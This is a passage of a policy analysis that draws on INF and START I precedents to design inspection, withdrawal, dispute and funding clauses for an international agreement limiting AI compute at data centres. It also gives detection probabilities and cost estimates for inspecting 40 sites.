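| Lapse and revival | INF Article XI(6) | Visits stop if the owner removes the power supply and restart if it returns | None, unless the state rejoins |
| Dispute body | INF Article XIII | The agreement's own council | A panel named in advance |
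| Refusal | INF Article VII(10) | The site counts as full | The five-year clock stops, and so do benefits |
| Close-out | START I Inspection Protocol, Annex 16 | Site by site | One date for all sites |
| Right to inspect others | INF Article XI; START I Article XI | Unchanged | One visit for each visit the state admits |

### Starting the clock

In the closure version, the owner's government gives 30 days' notice of the date a site will be empty, and inspectors have 60 days after that date to confirm that it is. If they don't come, the site counts as empty, so the other side cannot hold up a closure by staying away.

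The owner should also empty a site one whole cluster at a time. The INF Treaty, in the text published by NTI, required the Soviet Union to withdraw its SS-20s in complete regiments of two or three battalions, and the United States to withdraw its Pershings in complete batteries. Inspectors can check the removal of a whole unit against the declaration more easily than the removal of items one by one.

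The INF Treaty used one inspection period for all bases, starting in June 1988. This suited the treaty because every base closed within about three years. Owners will keep closing data centres for as long as an AI agreement lasts, so each site's inspection period needs its own start date. If a country empties eight data centres a year and each stays on the inspection list for five years, the list will settle at 40 sites.

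A departing state would instead declare all its sites and chips on the day it gave notice. Inspectors would then visit every site during the notice period, while their ordinary rights still applied. START I is a rough guide to how long this takes. Its inspection protocol, published by FAS, gave each side 120 days for baseline inspections and allowed ten baseline or new facility visits at once. In 1995 that was enough to inspect 72 sites in the former Soviet Union. Inspectors might therefore be able to visit forty data centres within the four months' notice that Finke recommends, although counting chips could take longer than counting missiles.

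### What inspectors would be looking for

Under the closure version, undeclared chips found in an emptied building are a breach. After a withdrawal they might not be, because a state that has left the agreement can lawfully buy chips and train models. If a survival clause preserved only the right to visit, inspectors would be looking for something that was no longer forbidden.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by having the state give up its chips before it leaves, and it includes no inspections afterwards. If a former member then worked towards superintelligence, the others could respond with "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

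The withdrawal version here requires less. For five years, the state must keep its list of sites and chips accurate, add any new sites, and let inspectors check. It may use the chips as it likes, and a breach consists of a false declaration. A government that leaves the agreement to regain its freedom of action is more likely to accept this than a lasting limit on its chips. Its former partners would get early warning of a build-up but no power to stop it.

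START I is the better model for this version, because its inspectors mostly checked what they saw against declarations.

### Notice, access and early release

Under the missile treaties' notice rules, a government knew that inspectors were coming, but not which site they would visit. A government violating an AI agreement at two sites could start clearing both as soon as it received such notice. Under START I's minimum times, it would have at least 29 hours if it used the full nine hours allowed for transport. It would have to move more than 200 servers an hour to clear 6,250 in that time, but it could remove three servers, enough to exceed the 16-chip threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft, in one van.

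These rules are therefore good enough for large clusters but not for small ones. Cameras on the loading bays would help, and so would frequent visits, because a cheating owner would have to clear all its sites every time a team landed, wherever the team was going. The sites should also be easy to reach. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors be able to reach any large group of chips within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

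START I required inspectors' visas to be valid for at least two years. Under the same rule, a state that had withdrawn from an AI agreement might have to renew them twice during a five-year inspection period, and could quietly end inspections by not renewing them. The withdrawal version therefore requires the state to issue five-year visas before it withdraws.

Inspectors would also need legal protection in a country that no longer belonged to the agreement. The START I protocol gave its inspectors diplomatic immunity, which continued to cover acts they had performed on duty after they went home. It also required the host country to arrange urgent departures without undue delay. The survival clause should name both protections, because few inspectors would want to go without them.

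The closure version ends inspections at a site early if inspectors confirm that the owner has removed its power supply and cooling. Unlike the INF Treaty's similar rule for missile plants, it requires notice of a restart. The owner must give 30 days' notice before reconnecting the power, and inspections then resume for a new five-year period.

A departing state gets no such rule, because it could leave its data centres idle until the inspectors had gone and then start work.

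### What a yearly quota can detect

Suppose a country has 40 emptied sites on its list and has secretly put chips back into two of them. Inspectors choose the sites they visit at random. If N is the number of listed sites, d the number in breach and n the number of visits, the chance of visiting at least one guilty site is

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N, and C(N − d, n) is the number of ways to choose only innocent ones. The fraction is therefore the chance of missing every guilty site.

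If inspectors visit 20 of the 40 sites, the chance that they miss one guilty site is 20/40, and the chance that they then miss the other is 19/39. The chance of missing both is therefore 0.24, so inspectors have a 76 per cent chance of reaching at least one. That chance falls to 62 per cent with 15 visits and 44 per cent with ten. The INF Treaty's three quotas were 20, 15 and ten visits.

The formula assumes that a visit always reveals a breach, that the host gets no useful warning, that the chips stay in the same two buildings all year, and that both buildings are on the list. The table shows how the results change when each assumption fails on its own.

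| Case | 20 visits | 15 visits | 10 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 76% | 62% | 44% |
| A visit to a guilty site reveals the breach half the time | 44% | 34% | 24% |
| Inspectors may return to a site they have already visited that year | 64% | 54% | 40% |
| The chips are in place for only a fifth of the year | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| There is an even chance that the breach is at an unlisted site instead | 38% | 31% | 22% |

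A visit might fail because the evidence is hard to see or because the host has cleared the building in time. If half of all visits fail, 20 visits are worth about as much as ten perfect ones. Inspectors should rarely overlook halls full of servers at a site that is meant to be empty. At a departing state's working data centres, they would be looking for a few undeclared chips among thousands, and a success rate of one half might be optimistic.

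Return visits are worth allowing, even though they look wasteful in the table. If inspectors never go back to a site in the same year, a cheat can move its chips into a building they have just left. If any site may come up again on any visit, 20 visits give a 64 per cent chance of finding the chips, however often the cheat moves them. START I allowed at most two visits a year to the same closed site, so a return was still possible but the host was protected from repeated visits.

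A short breach is much harder to catch. If the chips are in place for ten weeks, only about four of the year's 20 visits will fall in that time. Cameras and power meters work better than more visits because they cover the weeks between visits.

Inspection quotas for listed sites don't help with unlisted sites, and a high quota may even encourage a cheat to use an unlisted site. For suspected sites, Scher and colleagues would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

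### When the quota should fall

The formula supports lowering the quota as the list gets shorter. If owners demolish half the 40 sites and these leave the list, ten visits to the remaining 20 give the same 76 per cent chance of finding at least one of two guilty sites as 20 visits gave before. But if the country keeps emptying eight data centres a year, the list stays at 40, and cutting the quota from 20 to ten lowers the chance to 44 per cent. The model clause therefore sets the quota at half the list instead of a fixed number.

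Growing confidence can also justify fewer visits. Suppose the other side initially sees a 20 per cent chance that a country is cheating at two of its 40 sites. After a year in which 20 visits find nothing, that estimate should drop to about 6 per cent, and after a second clean year to about 1.5 per cent. This reasoning works only if a country that has complied so far is likely to keep complying.

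A country willing to wait would cheat after the annual quota of visits had fallen. With 80 visits over five years, inspectors could make 20 in each of the first two years, 15 in each of the next two and ten in the last. A country that cheated only in the fifth year would then face a 44 per cent chance of a visit to a site where it was cheating. If inspectors instead made 16 visits every year, the chance would be 65 per cent in whichever year it cheated.

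A late breach could also be the most dangerous, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips. The risk from an emptied data centre declines only if its owner dismantles the power supply and cooling, or if the agreement also slows that research.

The argument for a falling quota no longer holds when a state leaves the agreement. Its clean record dates from when it accepted the limits, and it may have left because its interests had changed. Its capacity can also grow every year. If it starts with 40 sites and adds ten a year, it will have 80 after four years. Twenty visits would then have only a 44 per cent chance of reaching at least one of two sites with false declarations, and it would take about 40 visits to restore the original 76 per cent. If the number of visits has to be fixed in advance, it should rise over the period.

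### Whether a departing state may still inspect others

The missile treaties gave both sides the same inspection rights, and a state leaving an AI agreement would probably ask to keep its right to inspect the remaining members. If it left because it feared a rival, it would want to know what that rival was doing. It would also have less reason to admit inspectors if it could no longer send its own.

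The remaining members could reply that the departing state wanted an unfair advantage, since it would be free to train whatever it liked while checking that they still obeyed the limits. Visits to their newest data centres might also help it copy them.

The model clause lets the departing state make one visit for each visit it admits, to the same kind of site and only to count chips and check serial numbers. The departing state loses access to everything else that members learn from one another, particularly about what their chips are running. Each side can thus see the other's computing capacity, which they would most need to know if they were trying to avoid a race.

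One-for-one visits also mean that if a member turns away the former member's inspectors, the former member may turn away that member's inspectors until access resumes. In an agreement between only two countries, one withdrawal would end the treaty for both, so the survival clause would have to bind both equally.

The draft by Scher and colleagues entitles the United States and China to all the technical body's information without saying that they must still be members. A final agreement should say that this flow of information stops when either country leaves.

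### Disputes and refusals

The INF Treaty set no deadline for answering a complaint in the Special Verification Commission. Scher and colleagues propose giving a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the other government could take it to the agreement's council.

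That procedure could work for an emptied site, but it has a serious flaw when a state withdraws. The United States or China could give notice, keep its veto on the council for the 12-month notice period, and block challenge inspections on its own territory when other members most wanted them. The version for withdrawing states suspends the veto on the day of the notice. It also sends disputes to a small panel whose members the governments chose when they joined, because the departing state would soon have no seat on the council.

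The clause also has to define a refusal, or a host could delay inspectors indefinitely without saying no. In this illustration, a host is treated as refusing an inspection if inspectors are not inside the site within 24 hours of the arrival deadline. As under the INF Treaty, the failed visit does not count against the quota.

Fires, floods and attacks are fair reasons to delay an inspection. START I had a similar exception for mobile missiles that could not return to base because of events outside the owner's control. During baseline inspections, the owner had to give the missiles' coordinates or take the inspectors to them. An AI agreement could likewise require a data centre's owner to say where the chips are, leave the cameras and meters running, and offer another date within two weeks.

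The most useful precedent for responding to a refused inspection while a treaty is in force is the INF rule that a launch canister counted as a missile unless its owner proved otherwise. Under a similar rule, an emptied data centre that inspectors could not enter would count as having the computing capacity it had before it closed. If the agreement capped each country's computing capacity, that amount would count towards the cap. If there were no cap, the country would have to switch off the same capacity elsewhere until inspectors got in.

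This penalty needs no vote and no proof of guilt, and the country can end it at any time by letting inspectors in. Scher and colleagues would let the council demand extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions, but only after it agreed that there had been a violation.

Neither penalty would have much force against a state that had left. The withdrawal version instead pauses the five-year period for as long as the refusal lasts, adding at most two years. New START had no such rule, so it still expired on schedule in 2026 even though Russia had refused inspections in 2022. The pause does not give inspectors access, but it reduces what a state gains by stalling. A refusal also suspends the state's own visits to other countries and any benefits that members still offer it, such as chips for supervised use.

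Scher and colleagues mention stronger tools that members could install in advance. American and Chinese officials could put switches in each other's data centres to shut down the chips permanently. New chips could instead need regular approval from several countries to keep working. These tools would put pressure even on a country that made its own chips. But each government would be giving its main rival the means to disable its computers in a crisis, and engineers would have to build controls that a determined state could not remove.

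A promise not to attack might do more than a threat to persuade a departing state to accept inspections. In their draft, Scher and colleagues say that the state's cooperation will help other members avoid using force against it. The clause could go further by barring attacks on any data centre whose declaration inspectors had found accurate within the past year. An innocent state that feared air strikes would then have a strong reason to let inspectors in. But members might refuse to restrict their right to self-defence in this way, and the state might not believe them if they agreed.

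### A fixed end date or a condition

Finke compares ways of ending the limits on AI development themselves, and much of the analysis also applies to inspections. Finke rates a fixed date high for verifiability and precedent but low for accuracy, because the date is set without knowing when the danger will pass. A condition based on progress in AI safety and preparedness rates high for accuracy but low for precedent. None of the treaties in Finke's survey named a condition that would end the whole treaty. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, with a possible two-year extension.

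For an emptied data centre, negotiators can set a condition for ending inspections early that is both accurate and verifiable. The condition can be physical, such as the removal of the power supply, which inspectors can check in an afternoon. Under the closure version, inspections therefore end on a fixed date, or earlier if the owner makes the building unusable.

Finke warns that AI companies might use the last months before a fixed expiry to prepare for a burst of development. Owners of emptied data centres could do the same by keeping the power and cooling ready for when inspections end. A separate inspection period for each site limits this risk, because only a few sites leave the list at a time. An owner who refilled a site would still have to declare it as a working site, and ordinary inspections would then apply.

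Making the end of inspections depend on a condition would work badly after a withdrawal. Scher and colleagues, for example, would consider lifting their restrictions once, among other things, researchers had spent several years successfully solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). A former member and its old partners would be unlikely to agree on when that had happened. Inspections might never end if the partners decided, or might end at once if the former member did. A fixed date, extended only for refusals, lets the departing government know before it signs how long its commitment would last.

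An AI agreement should settle the closing arrangements from the start, because a state that has left may not come back to negotiate them. The 2009 agreement on closing the Votkinsk post, published by Scoop, can serve as a template. Under it, equipment in a "dual key" system, which presumably needed both sides to unlock it, went back to the United States unless the team leader and the Russian escorts agreed otherwise.

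An AI clause would need an extra rule for the data inside the cameras and meters. The simplest would have the inspectors copy what they needed for the final report and then erase the rest, with both sides watching. Inspectors would also have to keep what they had learned confidential after their assignments ended, as they did under START I, because a company that had opened its data centres to foreign inspectors would expect it.

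## What inspections cost and how they would be staffed and carried out

Short-notice visits were the cheaper part of the missile inspections. Most of the money went on the resident teams at missile plants and on guarding the host's secrets from them. Costs under an AI agreement would probably follow a similar pattern. A rough estimate for inspecting 40 data centres over five years is $0.5 billion to $3.2 billion, depending mainly on how many inspectors live at the sites.

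### The American bill for the INF Treaty

The first forecasts were high. In January 1988, US defense secretary Frank Carlucci told a Senate committee that the new inspection agency would spend $180 million to $200 million that fiscal year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance*. Harahan reports initial estimates of up to 400 staff and a yearly budget of more than $120 million. US consumer prices are now about 2.8 times their 1988 level, so Carlucci's figure would be $500 million to $560 million today and Harahan's about $340 million.

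The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) gives the most detailed cost breakdown, using the INF Treaty as its worked example. The last column below shows its 1990 prices multiplied by 2.5 to allow for inflation.

| Cost to the United States | Inspecting Soviet sites (1990 dollars) | Hosting Soviet inspectors (1990 dollars) | Both, in today's dollars |
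|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and close-out visits, one-time | $15–25m | $10–55m | $63–200m |
| Eliminations, one-time | $15–30m | $55–135m | $175–413m |
| Setting up the plant monitoring posts, one-time | $45–50m | $105–110m | $375–400m |
| Short-notice visits, per year | $1–2m | $1–10m | $5–30m |
| Running the monitoring posts, per year | $10–20m | $20–30m | $75–125m |

The hosting figure for eliminations includes the cost of destroying America's own missiles. Research, planning and management were additional costs. The office expected a total of $775 million to $1.55 billion over the treaty's 13 years of inspections, or $1.9 billion to $3.9 billion in today's money. The two monitoring posts accounted for more than half of that.

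By 1987, the Pershing II had cost $2.6 billion and the ground-launched cruise missile $3.45 billion, according to GAO's *INF Treaty* (1988). The United States therefore expected inspections and eliminations to cost between about an eighth and a quarter as much as the missiles had. A KH-11 spy satellite reportedly cost around $1.5 billion, but the budget office left satellites out of its total because their real costs were secret.

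These figures measure the whole economic cost, including soldiers' pay and wear on aircraft that the Air Force already owned. The amount added to the federal budget was smaller, and nobody seems to have known it exactly. GAO, the US government's audit office, found in *Arms Control* (1991) that agencies did not always record treaty costs separately. The agencies' figures also left out the salaries of full-time military staff and of everyone on temporary assignment. A budget for the inspection agency alone would therefore understate the cost of inspections.

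The agency's staff numbers are clearer. It started with 40 people in February 1988 and had 241 by the end of 1990, according to *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997). It then grew to 517 in 1991 and more than 840 by the end of 1996, mostly because the US government gave it other treaties to handle, including one on tanks and artillery in Europe. The 1990 figure is the best guide to how many staff the INF Treaty needed, though some of those people were already preparing for the other treaties.

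### Why visits were cheap and resident posts were not

The Congressional Budget Office allowed $250 a day for each soldier on an inspection team and $500 for each private contractor, including living expenses and hardship pay. It counted each trip as twice its actual length to cover preparation, debriefing and rest, so ten soldiers on a seven-day trip cost $35,000. The flight could add up to $80,000, for a total of up to $115,000, or about $290,000 in today's money.

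Teams of 30 worked three-week rotations at Votkinsk. At the contractors' rate, which the office used, one rotation cost $645,000 to $780,000 including flights. About 15 rotations a year would cost $10 million to $12 million, near the bottom of the office's range for the post. In today's money, that range is $25 million to $50 million a year.

Votkinsk was also expensive to equip. The CargoScan X-ray machine cost about $40 million, including development. In January 1989 the US Air Force flew ten cargo planes of supplies to Izhevsk, the nearest large city, where it was close to minus 40 and the snow was about a metre deep.

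Hosting inspectors cost even more. The United States needed 50 to 60 people on each rotation to look after 30 Soviet inspectors at Magna. The inspectors' apartments, including a swimming pool and a tennis court, cost $1.6 million. The United States also reportedly spent about $100 million ($250 million in today's money) on securing communications near the plant so that the inspectors could not listen in.

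The Soviet Union spent less. It put no imaging machine at Magna and sent many of its inspectors on Aeroflot, the state airline. This was cheaper than special flights but gave the Americans more warning.

The office's forecast for START was much higher, at $100 million to $390 million a year in 1990 dollars. This was probably too high, because it assumed that each side would monitor four or five of the other's plants, and Russia never opened a START I post in the United States. The forecast's figures for suspect-site inspections are still useful. The office estimated that inspecting Soviet plants would cost $1 million to $2 million a year, but receiving Soviet inspectors at American plants could cost up to $100 million. It expected 10 to 20 such inspections a year, each of which could cost a factory up to $5 million in lost production.

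### Who paid for what

Under the INF Treaty, the inspecting country paid its own people and flew them to the point of entry. From there the host paid for transport, escorts, meals and lodging. At the missile plants, the inspecting country bought its own sensors, and the host built the fences and roads. According to Harahan, the host also built the permanent housing, but the treaty required the inspecting country to pay for it.

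For the two treaties on underground nuclear tests, by contrast, the Congressional Budget Office expected the inspecting side to pay for almost everything except building lodging. This arrangement would suit an AI agreement better after a government withdrew, because that government could otherwise obstruct inspections by refusing to pay for buses and hotels.

### Getting inspectors to the site

START I let each side list up to 400 inspectors for visits and 300 monitors for the missile plants. According to the protocol published by FAS, a government could change its lists once every 21 days and add up to 30 inspectors and 25 monitors each time. The other government then had 30 days to issue visas to the people it accepted. It could reject an inspector only on narrow legal grounds, but could reject any monitor it found unacceptable. The stricter rule for monitors was reasonable, because they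 would live beside a missile plant for weeks.

Most of these arrangements would work for data centres with small changes.

| Arrangement | Under the missile treaties | At data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector lists and visas | Names agreed in advance | Carries over, with a rule against inspectors who recently worked for a rival company |
| Points of entry | A few named airports | Carries over |
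| Aircraft | Mostly military transport planes | Ordinary flights would usually do |
| Escorts | Military officers | Officials, plus the owner's engineers |
| Interpreters | At least two in a team of ten | Carries over, but they must know computer hardware |
| Equipment checks | Escorts examined tape measures and cameras | Much harder, because any electronic device could hide another function |
| Immunity for papers | The host could not read or seize them | Needs an exception for data storage |
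| Housing | Purpose-built for resident teams | Hotels for visits; flats for resident teams |

The rules on inspectors' immunity need the biggest change. START I protected inspectors' papers and correspondence in the same way as a diplomat's. An inspector's papers from a missile base might contain a site diagram and some measurements, but a memory card from a data centre could hold an entire AI model. An AI agreement should protect the inspectors themselves and their written notes, but not their electronic devices. The simplest rule would be that both sides must check any device that can store data before it leaves the site.

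Military aircraft mattered in 1988 because there were many inspections and the bases were remote. In the first 60 days, the US Air Force flew 54 missions from Frankfurt to Moscow and 31 from Japan to Ulan-Ude in Siberia. Data centre inspectors would make far fewer trips. Booking commercial seats might give the host some extra warning that a team was coming, but would not reveal which site the team had chosen.

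The INF Treaty also required a diplomat from the inspecting country to meet each team's plane. For this purpose, the United States set up a unit in its Moscow embassy and a small office in a hotel in Ulan-Ude. A state that leaves an AI agreement might be on bad terms with its former partners, so the survival clause should let a third country's embassy meet the inspectors instead.

Interpreting was tiring. Tamara Suwalow McKenna, a US Coast Guard officer, interpreted on 34 inspections in two years. She told Harahan that she had worried about not knowing the technical terms, but there were fewer than she expected. Teams were getting tired towards the end of the first round of inspections, and some people were away from home for two or three months.

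Private ownership is a harder problem for inspecting data centres than it was for inspecting missile bases, which belonged to the armed forces. The INF Treaty did open one private American site, the Hercules plant at Magna, to resident inspectors. After that experience, GAO advised giving contractors a chance to respond to treaty proposals that affected their property. The Congressional Budget Office thought the United States might sometimes have to refuse inspections of suspected sites because the Fourth Amendment to its constitution bars unreasonable searches. The same problem could arise often with AI data centres, because companies own most of the large American ones. Congress could deal with much of this problem in advance by making consent to inspections a condition of operating a covered data centre.

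### Hiring the inspectors

The US military already employed most of the people it needed for inspections in 1988, so the Pentagon could assign them to the new agency. According to Willford, the first inspectors included officers who had served in Pershing and cruise missile units or as attachés in Moscow, along with many Russian linguists. The Pentagon hired contractors mainly for the resident post at Votkinsk, under a first contract worth $1.8 million.

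Governments have few people who know how to run a large AI data centre. Most people with that knowledge work for the companies that the inspectors would visit, often for much more than a government pays. An AI engineer might cost $4,000 a working day, or $880,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, while the budget office's rate for contractors would now be $1,250 a day, or $275,000 a year.

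Although the difference in rates is large per person, it would add little to the cost of the whole programme, because good technicians can do most of a team's work at a data centre. If two of the ten inspectors were engineers on the higher rate, the average cost per person would be $1,800 a day. This would add about $4 million over the 75 visits costed below.

Finding willing engineers could be harder than paying them. The job would involve weeks of travel, long-term secrecy and probably a ban on working for some AI companies afterwards. Companies would also object to an inspector who had just left a competitor or planned to join one. Governments might do better to train their own people or borrow engineers from universities and national laboratories.

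Inspections would need few people. Twenty visits a year, each by ten inspectors for five days, would take 1,000 inspector-days, or 2,000 paid days including preparation and rest. That is full-time work for about nine people. The busiest time would be the notice period before a withdrawal, when inspectors would have to visit every site. Forty visits in four months would take 4,000 paid days, or about 55 people working full-time for that period. The United States trained 20 teams for the first round of INF inspections in 1988, and at times fewer than 15 of its inspection agency's 120 staff were in Washington.

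Members would have to train these people before any state gave notice. GAO found that a government needed to identify and hire inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty took effect. Finke recommends four months' notice, so a government that started hiring on the day of the notice might not have a team ready until after the state had left. Members should keep a trained reserve and practise with it. In the spring of 1988 the Americans held full-scale mock inspections at all 31 of their INF sites, and they later held about 100 to prepare for the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

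Inspections also need funding early. The budget office warned that Congress might not want to fund inspections before it approved a treaty, so the armed forces might have to pay for the first buildings out of other budgets. An AI agreement could avoid this with a start-up fund that members pay into when they sign.

### A cost estimate for 40 data centres

Suppose inspectors make 20 visits to a country's 40 listed sites in each of the first two years, 15 in the third and ten in each of the last two, for a total of 75 visits. If each visit takes ten inspectors five days, including travel, the total is 3,750 inspector-days. At two paid days for each inspector-day, that comes to 7,500 paid days.

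Inspectors also live at three other sites, perhaps two chip stores and a chip factory. The table gives the cost over five years in today's dollars. Many inputs are American missile costs from 1990, adjusted for inflation, so the table is only a guide to the likely scale.

| Cost over five years | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspecting side** | | |
| Pay and travel for 75 visits | $12m | $45m |
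| Resident teams at three sites | $125m | $750m |
| Cameras, meters, seals and other equipment | $20m | $200m |
| Secretariat | $63m | $188m |
| **Host side** | | |
| Escorts and transport for 75 visits | $3m | $22m |
| Escorts for the resident teams | $250m | $1,125m |
| Site preparation and security | $25m | $850m |
| Downtime | $1m | $64m |
| **Total** | **$499m** | **$3,244m** |

The low case for the visits allows $1,250 a day for each inspector and $30,000 a trip for travel. The high case allows $4,000 a day for each inspector and $200,000 a trip for travel, roughly the cost of using a military aircraft. The host's costs for each visit come from the budget office's figures for American bases.

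The resident teams have ten people at each site in the low case and 30 in the high case. The cost per person is based on Votkinsk, where a team of 30 cost $25 million to $50 million a year in today's money. The host's costs are based on Magna, where hosting a team of the same size cost $50 million to $75 million a year. The secretariat's cost is the amount the office allowed for managing the INF inspections.

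The equipment figures are the least certain, because much of what inspectors would want doesn't exist yet. The low case allows $500,000 a site for ordinary cameras, meters and seals. The high case allows $2.5 million a site, plus $100 million (about what CargoScan cost in today's money) to develop new equipment.

The estimate for site preparation uses the budget office's figure for changes to a base and practice inspections, now about $0.6 million to $2.5 million a site. The high case adds $250 million for security work at each of the three resident sites, the amount the United States spent at Magna.

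Starting from the low case and changing one input at a time gives a better idea of what matters:

| Change to the low case | Added cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 30 residents at each of the three sites instead of ten | $750m |
| Security work on the scale of Magna at the three sites | $750m |
| The high figure for equipment | $180m |
| The high figure for the secretariat | $125m |
| Shutting a whole data centre for a day on every visit | $63m |
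| Paying every visiting inspector $4,000 a day | $21m |
| Making 20 visits every year instead of reducing the number | $5m |

The total cost depends most on the number of resident inspectors and the security measures their presence requires. Without resident teams, the total would fall to about $124 million in the low case and $619 million in the high case. Cost is therefore another reason to station inspectors only where many chips pass through.

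Keeping the quota at 20 for all five years, as the model clause would for a list of 40 sites, adds 25 visits (last row). They cost about $5 million in the low case and $44 million in the high case, just over one per cent of the total either way. Saving money is therefore a poor reason to reduce the quota, though governments may still want fewer visits because of the disruption or the risk of spying.

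The high case seems generous compared with the budgets of existing inspection bodies. In the early 2020s the IAEA's safeguards budget was roughly €150 million a year, and the agency had a little under 300 inspectors for more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the worldwide ban on those weapons, had about 500 staff and an annual budget of roughly €70–80 million.

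In the high case, the inspecting side would spend about $237 million a year on 43 sites in one country, more than the IAEA spent on safeguards worldwide. Most of this would pay for 90 resident posts, whereas the IAEA relies heavily on cameras and seals. In the low case, the inspecting side would spend $44 million a year, which looks closer to normal practice.

### Downtime and security costs for operators

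The amount of work an owner loses during a visit depends on how much of a working data centre has to stop, and is almost nothing if the data centre has already been emptied.

The 50,000 H100s in the earlier example, housed in 6,250 servers, would be worth about $1.6 billion at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. If the owner expects them to last five years, each day of use is worth about $860,000. Opening 100 servers for a day would idle 1.6 per cent of the chips and cost less than $14,000. Shutting the whole site for a day would cost about 60 times as much, and more if the operator lost customers or had to restart a long training run.

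Inspectors should check small random samples and let the rest of the site keep running. They could schedule intrusive work, such as fitting sensors, during the owner's planned maintenance. The Congressional Budget Office included compensation to private owners for lost output in its cost estimates, and an AI agreement could provide such compensation too. It would cost little if inspectors used samples, and it would give companies less reason to fight the inspections in court.

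Security could cost much more than downtime. If all 40 sites needed as much security work as Magna, that work would cost $10 billion, several times all other costs combined in the high case. Emptied buildings seem unlikely to need so much, since they hold no models or customer data. The need is more plausible at working data centres run by leading AI companies, whose models may be worth billions of dollars.

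The best way to limit this cost is to limit what inspectors bring and where they go. A team with paper forms and a host-controlled camera needs less watching than one with its own computers. Permanent sensors on a data centre's network would need much more protection, so the methods that could reveal most about what the chips are doing may also be the most expensive to host. The estimate does not include such sensors at all 40 sites.

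### Inspection costs and the price of a data centre

The inspections would be cheap compared with the computers. If each of the 40 sites had 50,000 H100s, the chips would together be worth about $62 billion at Scher and colleagues' price. Five years of inspections would cost between 0.8 and 5 per cent of that.

The inspections would also cost much less than one of the largest new sites. Colossus 2 has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and that many H100s would have cost about $46 billion in 2025. SpaceXAI probably paid less per unit of computing, because newer chips are better value. Even at half that price, the site's chips would have cost seven times as much as the inspections in the high case.

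The budget office expected the arms treaties of the early 1990s to save the United States at least $9 billion a year in defence spending, and compliance and inspections to cost at most $0.7 billion a year. An AI agreement would lack this financial advantage because limiting AI would leave expensive computers idle. That loss could easily exceed the cost of inspections, and governments would have to justify it by the danger they were avoiding.

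### Who pays once a state has left

While a state belongs to the agreement, it could pay its own costs, as each side did under the INF Treaty, or all members could contribute to a common budget. A common budget is fairer to small countries but depends on its largest contributors. The United States paid almost 40 per cent of the IAEA's safeguards budget in 1997, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. If a country with a similar share left an AI agreement, the inspectors could lose much of their funding just when they needed to make more visits.

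The state that left the agreement would also have little reason to keep paying for escorts, transport and staff time. Members could sue for the money, but they would need the inspections long before a court ruled.

Members could instead pay into a reserve fund while they all still belonged to the agreement. Five years of visits without resident teams would cost an estimated $124 million to $619 million, depending mostly on equipment and the secretariat. The fund should also cover visits to every site during the notice period, for which inspectors' pay and travel would cost up to about $24 million. A bank in a neutral country could hold the money, under rules that stopped any one government from blocking payments.

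The fund should also pay the former member's hosting costs. Escorts and transport for 75 visits would come to no more than about $22 million, which is little to spend to remove one excuse for refusing inspections. The fund could reimburse the state after each completed visit, so the state would get nothing for any it refused. Payments on this scale would not persuade a government determined to keep inspectors out.
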